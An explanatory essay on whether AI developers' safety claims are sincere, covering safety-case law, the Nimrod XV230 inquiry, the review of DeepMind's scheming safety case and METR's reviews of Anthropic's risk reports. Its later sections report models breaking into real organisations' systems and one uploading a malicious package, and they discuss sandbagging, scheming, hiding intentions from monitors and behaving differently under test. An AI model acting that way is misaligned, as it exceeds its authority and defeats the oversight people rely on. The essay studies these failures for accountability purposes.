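New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates what large AI developers say about safety. The version the legislature passed that June prohibited false or misleading statements only if the developer made them knowingly, so it would not have covered careless but sincere ones. Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The act's penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and developers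 must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union relies more on requiring developers to explain themselves to a regulator. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign the code's safety chapter, they agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Naming those conditions makes a developer's sincerity easier to judge, because the developer cannot easily ignore them later.

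From August 2026, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because negligence is enough, a developer could be fined even if it sincerely believed what it said. But the public sees at most a summary of the model reports, so Europe's rules may inform the regulator more than anyone else.

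Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Whether a federal law would keep anything like California's rule on false statements depends on its final wording.

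### Sincere claims without evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, doesn't have to prove insincerity. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. Brinsa (2026) notes in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that guesses correctly still breaks this substantiation rule, whereas under *Virginia Bankshares* a speaker who states an insincere opinion isn't liable if it turns out to be true.

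How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing the claim and what experts in the field would think adequate. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of support, such as "two clinical trials prove", the company must have at least that much.

In September 2024, the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which sold an online service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. It did not need to prove what the founder believed. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

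The standard is harder to apply to claims about catastrophic risk. Brinsa, a consultant, suggests that words like "sandboxed" and "monitored" can be harmless embellishment in one context and a testable product claim in another, such as a sales presentation to a business customer. A long technical report on whether a model might help to build a weapon is less like an ordinary advertisement, and the FTC would have to show that the report influenced customers. The agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but had not said whether it would allege deception.

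### Honesty or vagueness

A company can avoid liability for false statements by telling the truth or by saying less. *Omnicare*'s lawyers warned that many companies would stop publishing opinions. Mondaq's *Context, Reasons, Hedges and Disclaimers* (2015) likewise said that the ruling might affect whether and how companies express opinions. The discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the rule also gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

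Kagan was unconvinced, arguing that sellers have strong commercial reasons to keep talking and that a company can protect itself by revealing the basis of its opinion or admitting that it is tentative. If the law silenced misleading opinions, she thought, that would be "all to the good". Her reply works better for televisions, which nobody can sell without describing them, than for AI risk, because a developer can sell a chatbot without ever publishing the probability that it will cause a catastrophe.

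Mandatory disclosure partly solves this problem. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, so they cannot stay completely silent. But the law doesn't require them to state a probability, and executives can still decline to discuss the subject in interviews. Vague statements are also somewhat safer under the case law. S&P's general assurances were easier to defend than its specific ones, and a precise figure implies more research than a general description.

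Of Kagan's two forms of protection, revealing the basis for an opinion is more informative than admitting that the opinion may be wrong. A developer might disclose that it tested a model for 200 hours but did not examine how the model behaves over several weeks. Outsiders can use that information, and a later leak could contradict it. A statement that "our methods are imperfect and we may be wrong" fits almost any company, whatever it believes. Laws that require developers to state the evidence for their conclusions are therefore more likely to produce honesty than laws that only punish false conclusions.

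Liability could still make specific claims more credible. Suppose 60% of companies that believe their safety claims would publish a specific figure with its basis, but only 30% of companies that doubt their claims would, because they fear what a lawsuit might uncover. An outsider who started at even odds would put the probability that a company believes its claims at about 67% after seeing such a figure and about 36% after seeing only a vague assurance. If lawyers persuaded all the companies to be vague, the outsider would learn nothing from the vagueness.

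## Safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft and a Google DeepMind model

A company that reveals the basis for a safety claim gives outsiders something to check. British regulators have long required this in defence, nuclear power and rail, where the makers of a new system must present a safety case before getting approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

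### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains a claim about what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence consists of test results, records and calculations, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. A careful author also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the argument if true. The table shows an invented safety case for an electric heater.

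| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The heater will not start a fire in normal workshop use for five years |
| Argument | A fire needs a very hot surface and something flammable touching it, and the design prevents both |
| Evidence | Twenty new heaters stayed below 150°C for 500 hours, and the guard survived 1,000 knocks |
| Defeater | Dust might make an old heater run hotter than a new one |

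The argument can fail even when every test result is correct, but readers tend to look at the evidence. For example, the heater could have a cool surface and a sturdy guard and still start a fire through a spark from its switch.

Suppose the company is 95% sure that the surface stays cool and 95% sure that the guard holds. If the two protections fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.05 × 0.05), or 99.75%. But if the company is only 80% sure that a fire needs both conditions, its case supports only about 80% confidence in the main claim (0.80 × 0.9975). Running the heaters for another 5,000 hours would hardly raise that figure, so even a long safety case can depend mostly on one untested assumption.

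### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, the Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot-air duct at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

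The Nimrod already had a safety case. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence project team completed it, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

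His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what went wrong. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which probably destroyed XV230, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

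In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during mid-air refuelling, and the aircraft did not get its permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989. Roughly 20 of the 32 years of flying before work on the safety case began therefore provided no evidence about that danger. In November 2004, while that work was still going on, part of the same hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

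### Several states of belief in one document

The people involved made different claims, and some probably did not believe what they conveyed. The last column of the table is an interpretation of Haddon-Cave's findings, using the four states of belief set out at the start.

| Who | What they conveyed | What lay behind it | Most likely state |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems managers | The analysis is complete | They knew that many hazards were open | Disbelief |
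| QinetiQ's representatives | An independent adviser has checked the work | They had not read the reports | Indifference |
| Ministry of Defence team | The fire hazard is tolerable | Their assessment was badly flawed | Unfounded belief |
| Nearly everyone | The aircraft is safe | It had flown for 30 years | Unfounded belief |

The managers who hid the open hazards were insincere about the paperwork, but they may well have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. That belief would help explain the concealment, since leaving a form incomplete seems harmless to someone already sure the aircraft is safe. The belief was probably motivated, because questioning it would have created more work for people under heavy pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation, for example, had a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years.

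A coroner accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected this and blamed structure, culture and procedure, "not indifference". He meant that people cared about the crews. This is compatible with the table, because an adviser can care about safety and still sign a document without any view on whether it is true.

The customer or the adviser could easily have detected this deception by reading BAE Systems' own reports, which included the open hazards, or by asking how many hazards were still open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures.

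### Safety work that can only reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle, such as a nuclear attack, a reactor meltdown or a huge oil spill. The plans have no chance of working, but they symbolise control to the public and to the organisations that write them. Clarke's summary describes a world where people "have to think they can control the uncontrollable", which sounds more like motivated belief than lying.

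The Nimrod safety case reassured people in the same way, but this was less excusable because the aircraft could be inspected and its crews questioned, whereas Clarke's planners had no experience of the disasters they were planning for.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term probative blindness for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. The extreme case is an activity that could not have revealed any danger that existed. An adviser who signs without reading will sign whether the aircraft is safe or dangerous, so the signature has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Nobody has to be insincere for this to happen. A team can spend years on real analysis and sincerely feel reassured by it, without noticing that no result would have changed its conclusion.

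Haddon-Cave thought many military safety cases had this problem. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced huge documents, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good. He had seen argument diagrams several yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints.

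He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" and having the armed forces write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also agreed with two experts at the University of York that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The problem has also appeared in Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle programme, where *When complicated governance meets complex reality* (2026) identifies suppressed feedback and assurance detached from its context.

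### Leveson's objection and the defenders' reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The experiments with competitive debaters make this plausible, since a few minutes of preparing one side shifted what the debaters privately believed. Running safety cases better would not fully solve this, because the bias comes from the task of arguing for one side.

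Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reply on behalf of a research community that has developed these methods since the 1990s. They dismiss some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also concede that the evidence for the benefits of safety cases is poor. Reports of success are little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main review relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. They argue that few safety activities have better evidence, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed prescriptive standards.

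This reply is candid, but it partly defends how safety cases ought to work. Work on the Nimrod safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, complain that AI developers also write their safety cases after building the model. These developers argue that a model is safe because tests at deployment found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made long before deployment, and tests are only part of the case for its safety.

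Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but warns that they can become a "comfort blanket". As a partial remedy, Leveson suggests having someone try to show that the system is unsafe. Reviewers of a safety case for an AI model recently tried this.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad. It did not try to prove that the goals were good, which would have been much harder.

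DeepMind's argument resembles the one for the heater. DeepMind claimed that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the most skilled humans at acting without detection (stealth) and had at least a basic understanding of itself and its circumstances (situational awareness). It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. The six reviewers worked on it about one day a week for three months. Their affiliations include the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London. Between them they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could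 comment on a draft. The reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's opinion would anchor the others. They then checked the scope and logic of the argument, worked out their own account of how severe harm could arise, and weighed the test results. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails. In all this work, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

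Many of the gaps they found concern what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they used their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It had not specified which tools the model could use, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's abstract called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the main claim in its diagram was that the model "could not" cause it.

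The reviewers also disputed the premise that a model would need so much stealth to cause harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers even though nobody was hiding anything.

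The outage works as a counterexample to the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, but less well against the narrower claim about scheming, because it was an accident. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm. Still, they are right that DeepMind's whole case depends on a premise it barely supported and, as with the heater, better test results could not make up for that.

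The test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. This was partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging could affect the tests of both abilities, so both halves of the case could fail for the same reason. DeepMind itself had listed some ways its argument could be wrong, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

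Some of the criticism depends on the standard the reviewers chose. They judged DeepMind's argument against Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create. Their complaints about the argument's format therefore deserve less weight than those about undefined terms and weak evidence. They also held the argument to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

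### Conflicting incentives and sincerity

The reviewers warn that "confirmation bias and conflicted incentives" can weaken safety cases that developers write about their own systems. They do not accuse DeepMind of bad faith and say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They praise DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually open about the structure of its argument. They also list possible reasons for publishing the safety case, including supporting a deployment decision, inviting feedback, pre-empting criticism and heading off regulation. The list is speculative, but it shows that a developer could publish the same document for many different reasons.

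None of the gaps shows that DeepMind doubted its conclusion. Publishing the argument and the tests made its mistakes easier to find, which is some evidence of sincerity. The evidence would be stronger if DeepMind had committed to act on the result, much as the use test requires banks to rely on their own risk estimates.

The reviewers worry that criticism like theirs could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. Reviews also take time, and this one appeared in April 2026, well after the period of about four months in which DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has worked more closely with a developer in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

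### Making a safety case harder to fake

A safety case tests sincerity better if it requires its authors to state what they would rather leave out. At the Nimrod handover, BAE Systems could mislead its customer mainly by staying silent. If BAE Systems had been required to state the number of open hazards on the first page, its managers would have had to reveal the problem or give a false number. A required list of defeaters works the same way if its entries are specific, such as "we tested only new heaters".

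Recorded dissent is useful for a similar reason. An organisation that believes its claim can print an engineer's objection next to its answer, while one that doubts the claim may fear that readers will find the objection more convincing. But the absence of dissent means little unless the organisation records whom it asked. The Nimrod's ground crews raised no objection to the aircraft's safety case, but most of them had never heard of it.

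Authors can also state in advance which results would reverse their conclusion. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain what behaviour by the model would invalidate its case. This matters especially for AI, because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case says the model lacks, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. A developer that privately expects its next model to cross a threshold has a reason not to publish that threshold, whereas a developer that believes it has a comfortable margin loses little by publishing. The original threshold has to stay on record, or the developer can relax it later, as NASA did with its rules for cracked turbine blades.

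These features do less to expose indifference, because an organisation can fill in every section of a document that none of its decision-makers understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say they think this is becoming more likely as developers hurry and use AI to write more of their documents. They propose that a decision-maker sign a personal statement of what they do and do not understand, and support it by showing that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would follow if conditions changed. A QinetiQ representative who had not read the reports would presumably have failed such a test. The team has devised tests of this kind but has not yet tried them on anyone.

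Motivated belief can persist despite all of this. A team that has talked itself into a conclusion will list the defeaters it thinks it has answered and choose thresholds it never expects to reach. The DeepMind reviewers therefore suggest that outsiders decide which part of a safety case is weakest before they read the developer's own assessment. If several outsiders independently find a weakness that the developer's list omits, the developer either missed it or chose not to mention it. The developer's internal review comments could help show which.

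## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to work mostly from public documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has shown the external reviewer METR much more. It publishes risk reports in which it estimates the catastrophic risk from its models and defends that estimate, and it has let METR read unpublished versions. The reports and reviews cover a little over a year, during which Anthropic changed its estimate and admitted some mistakes.

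### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025 as a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". They defined sabotage as autonomous actions by a misaligned model (one that acts on aims its developer did not intend) that contribute to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a standard set in advance.

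Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered four kinds of risk. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", and Anthropic used the same words in a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6. In a later report, Anthropic kept the "very low" rating but said the risk was higher than before, after seeing a model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment to "low". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's 186-page report, that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty. Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". It therefore published a higher risk rating than its arguments required, but it disclosed both the arguments and its doubts about them.

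Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". This makes the ratings hard to test. If one manager takes "low" to mean 1 in 100 and another takes it to mean 1 in 10,000, both can sincerely sign the same report. Outsiders can still learn something from the change in August, because Anthropic was comparing its new rating with its own earlier ones, but they cannot tell how much the risk rose.

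Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises to have extra precautions in place. According to the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is now the point at which automation doubles the pace of AI progress. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons now focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz found the research threshold harder to parse but acceptable, and worried that the weapons threshold ignores other ways a model could help to make a weapon. He expects any leading developer to modify a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed.

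NASA relaxed its rules for cracked turbine blades in a similar way, so each of Anthropic's changes deserves suspicion. But Anthropic announced the changes in the report itself, so readers can compare the old wording with the new. It also published a test score that readers can follow over time. In the test, models try to diagnose the causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, up from 54.8% for an earlier one. Outsiders will notice if a later model scores 90% and Anthropic then dismisses the test.

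### What METR could check

On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the pilot report with the passages it planned to remove and their replacements. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge how much it was redacting, whether its public reasons for the redactions were right, whether they fairly balanced its interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two organisations.

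METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered details that competitors could plausibly use, such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. Only a few mattered to METR's assessment, mainly estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that METR had seen these estimates. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, which is modestly useful because outsiders can allow for a gap only if they know it is there.

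Anthropic (2025) also let its technical employees read the text it had redacted. To mislead the public through the redactions, it would have needed many people who could compare the two versions to stay silent, far more than Merck and BAE Systems needed.

METR also requested attestations, which are statements by a named person or body that specified facts are true. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its score on tests of dangerous abilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

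One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be wrong. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and people or software can check that text for signs of bad intentions. Training that punishes a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its intentions instead of dropping them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A company that had lied in its first answer would probably not have looked for evidence against itself, so the mistake was probably sincere. But it might have gone uncorrected if METR had not asked for details.

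METR wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published, and that person contradicted nothing of substance. One interview is too few to show much about what Anthropic's researchers believed.

METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. This reply is narrower than the question, because an employee could complain that the report was too optimistic without alleging a breach of the safety policy. The reply still has some value, because a false denial would be risky when staff could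 contradict it.

A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic improved its report between the drafts, and some of the final issues were new, so the lower counts don't show whether Anthropic also persuaded METR to drop criticisms. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of Anthropic's pre-publication check for confidential information.

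METR handled this better the next year. It reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, published both reviews, and recommended the review of the version it had originally received. Readers could see from that review what METR had thought before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

### Why METR agreed

METR has agreed with the overall rating in every review, but seldom because Anthropic's argument convinced it.

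| Review | Rating METR accepted | Main grounds | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage: very low | The model's limited abilities, and experience with earlier models | The model might hide bad aims without writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage: very low but not negligible | Partly weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new abilities | Tests for misalignment might miss bad behaviour, partly because the model may recognise them |
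| May 2026 | Automated research: very low | Evidence that appeared after the model's release | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment: low | The models' limited abilities | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research: low | Largely evidence that Anthropic redacted | The models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

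Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). METR disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about how much the model could do on its own was a small survey of employees.

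The unpublished material reassured METR in some ways and raised doubts in others. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for ones that rewarded a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic had checked by hand that these looked no worse than the rest, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to secretly complete suspicious tasks was flawed in its method, and that the model was probably less capable of this than the published result implied. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it expect more undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report. The five redacted passages themselves had little influence on METR's conclusions.

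METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, was harsher. The section argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied on another small staff survey. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own later tests, and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field, suggested that the model could not do so.

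Later evidence can show that a claim was accurate, but not that there were good grounds for it when it was made. In February, Anthropic could not have known how the following months would go. METR's May review therefore supports the rating but also suggests that Anthropic was more confident than its published evidence justified. We would expect this pattern if Anthropic's belief was motivated or if it had left out private evidence.

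In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being able to do enough damage, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the unpublished version convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

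In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted the rating, but thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly passed the early-warning threshold by July. Anthropic disagreed. It had said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both views could be sincere, since nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. But Anthropic had a reason to prefer the lower estimate, because crossing the threshold would have called for precautions that it was still working on.

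METR's five agreements with Anthropic's risk ratings probably support those ratings less than their number suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would accept a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is not, because its methods miss some dangers. One agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. Five independent agreements would have a combined ratio of about 4.6, but these all came from one organisation that relied heavily on material from Anthropic, so the real one is probably closer to 1.4. The 70% is invented, but METR's October reviewers were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

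METR's main grounds for agreeing will also weaken as the models improve. If a rating is low because a model cannot do much harm, a low rating for a more capable model needs a different argument, and METR has repeatedly found Anthropic's other arguments too weak to rely on.

### Two mistakes that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In its February report, it listed them among its main protections and rated the risk from known types of weapon "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that the company later disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers. In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating to "low".

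The February rating was therefore wrong by Anthropic's own later judgement. The simplest explanation is that the people who set it believed the classifiers were working. If they had known about the gap, they could have closed it quietly and left the rating alone, since outsiders had little chance of discovering the problem. Candour was not the only reason to correct the rating, because knowingly leaving it in place could have cost Anthropic the good-faith protection in California's SB 53. But that law could matter only after someone had noticed the gap and reported it.

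The second mistake concerned tests of whether Claude could break into computer systems. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. One of these models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

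Anthropic's behaviour is good evidence that it believed the tests were offline. It ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests but would have made no sense if Anthropic had known the models could attack strangers. But the belief was poorly founded. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and trying to open a public website from inside them would have exposed the error. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered the problem only after an incident at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

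That search also missed an incident. Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set that the search had overlooked. METR's request therefore helped uncover an incident before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

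In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a test. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about this in March, when METR took reassurance from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's statement was still literally true, because it referred to public use. But knowing of no incidents is weaker evidence than there being none, particularly when the people looking for them have missed some before.

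Anthropic's explanation of the incidents is harder to judge than its belief about the tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. In its September assessment, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

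The letter resembles Merck's claim about naproxen. In both cases two explanations were available, and the company began with the one that cleared its product. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since a model can behave recklessly without having a hidden goal. Anthropic also corrected itself within months, while Merck defended its explanation for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. An early, convenient reading, sincerely held, is at least as plausible as a deliberate attempt to mislead.

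The record contains five factual errors, counting the checklist answer, the survey and the experiment with faulty methods. Four made the risk look smaller and one made it look larger. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would make the risk look smaller about 19% of the time (6 / 32). This is too weak to show a bias, though it would become more worrying if the next few errors also made the risk look smaller.

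In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defends the company by citing costly actions: its support for California's SB 53, its strict biological safeguards and a delay in releasing one of its models, Mythos. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic reported slowing some of its training to improve safety after the incidents. These actions are decent evidence that Anthropic takes AI risk seriously. They do not show that it believes its models' current risk is low, because a company that privately thought the risk was high would have had even more reason to take them.

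The record suggests that Anthropic mostly means what it publishes. The strongest evidence is that it has corrected claims outsiders could not have disproved. Mowshowitz judged the August report's openness separately from its arguments. He was impressed that Anthropic disclosed so much, provided it had not silently left out the worst of it, but he became less confident that the risk was low because he had expected better arguments.

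### Vetoes, redactions and embedded reviewers

In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges argued that METR is not independent. METR's working terms give this view some support. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews cannot know how a company's power to veto affects what reviewers write, or whether a company has vetoed other reviews.

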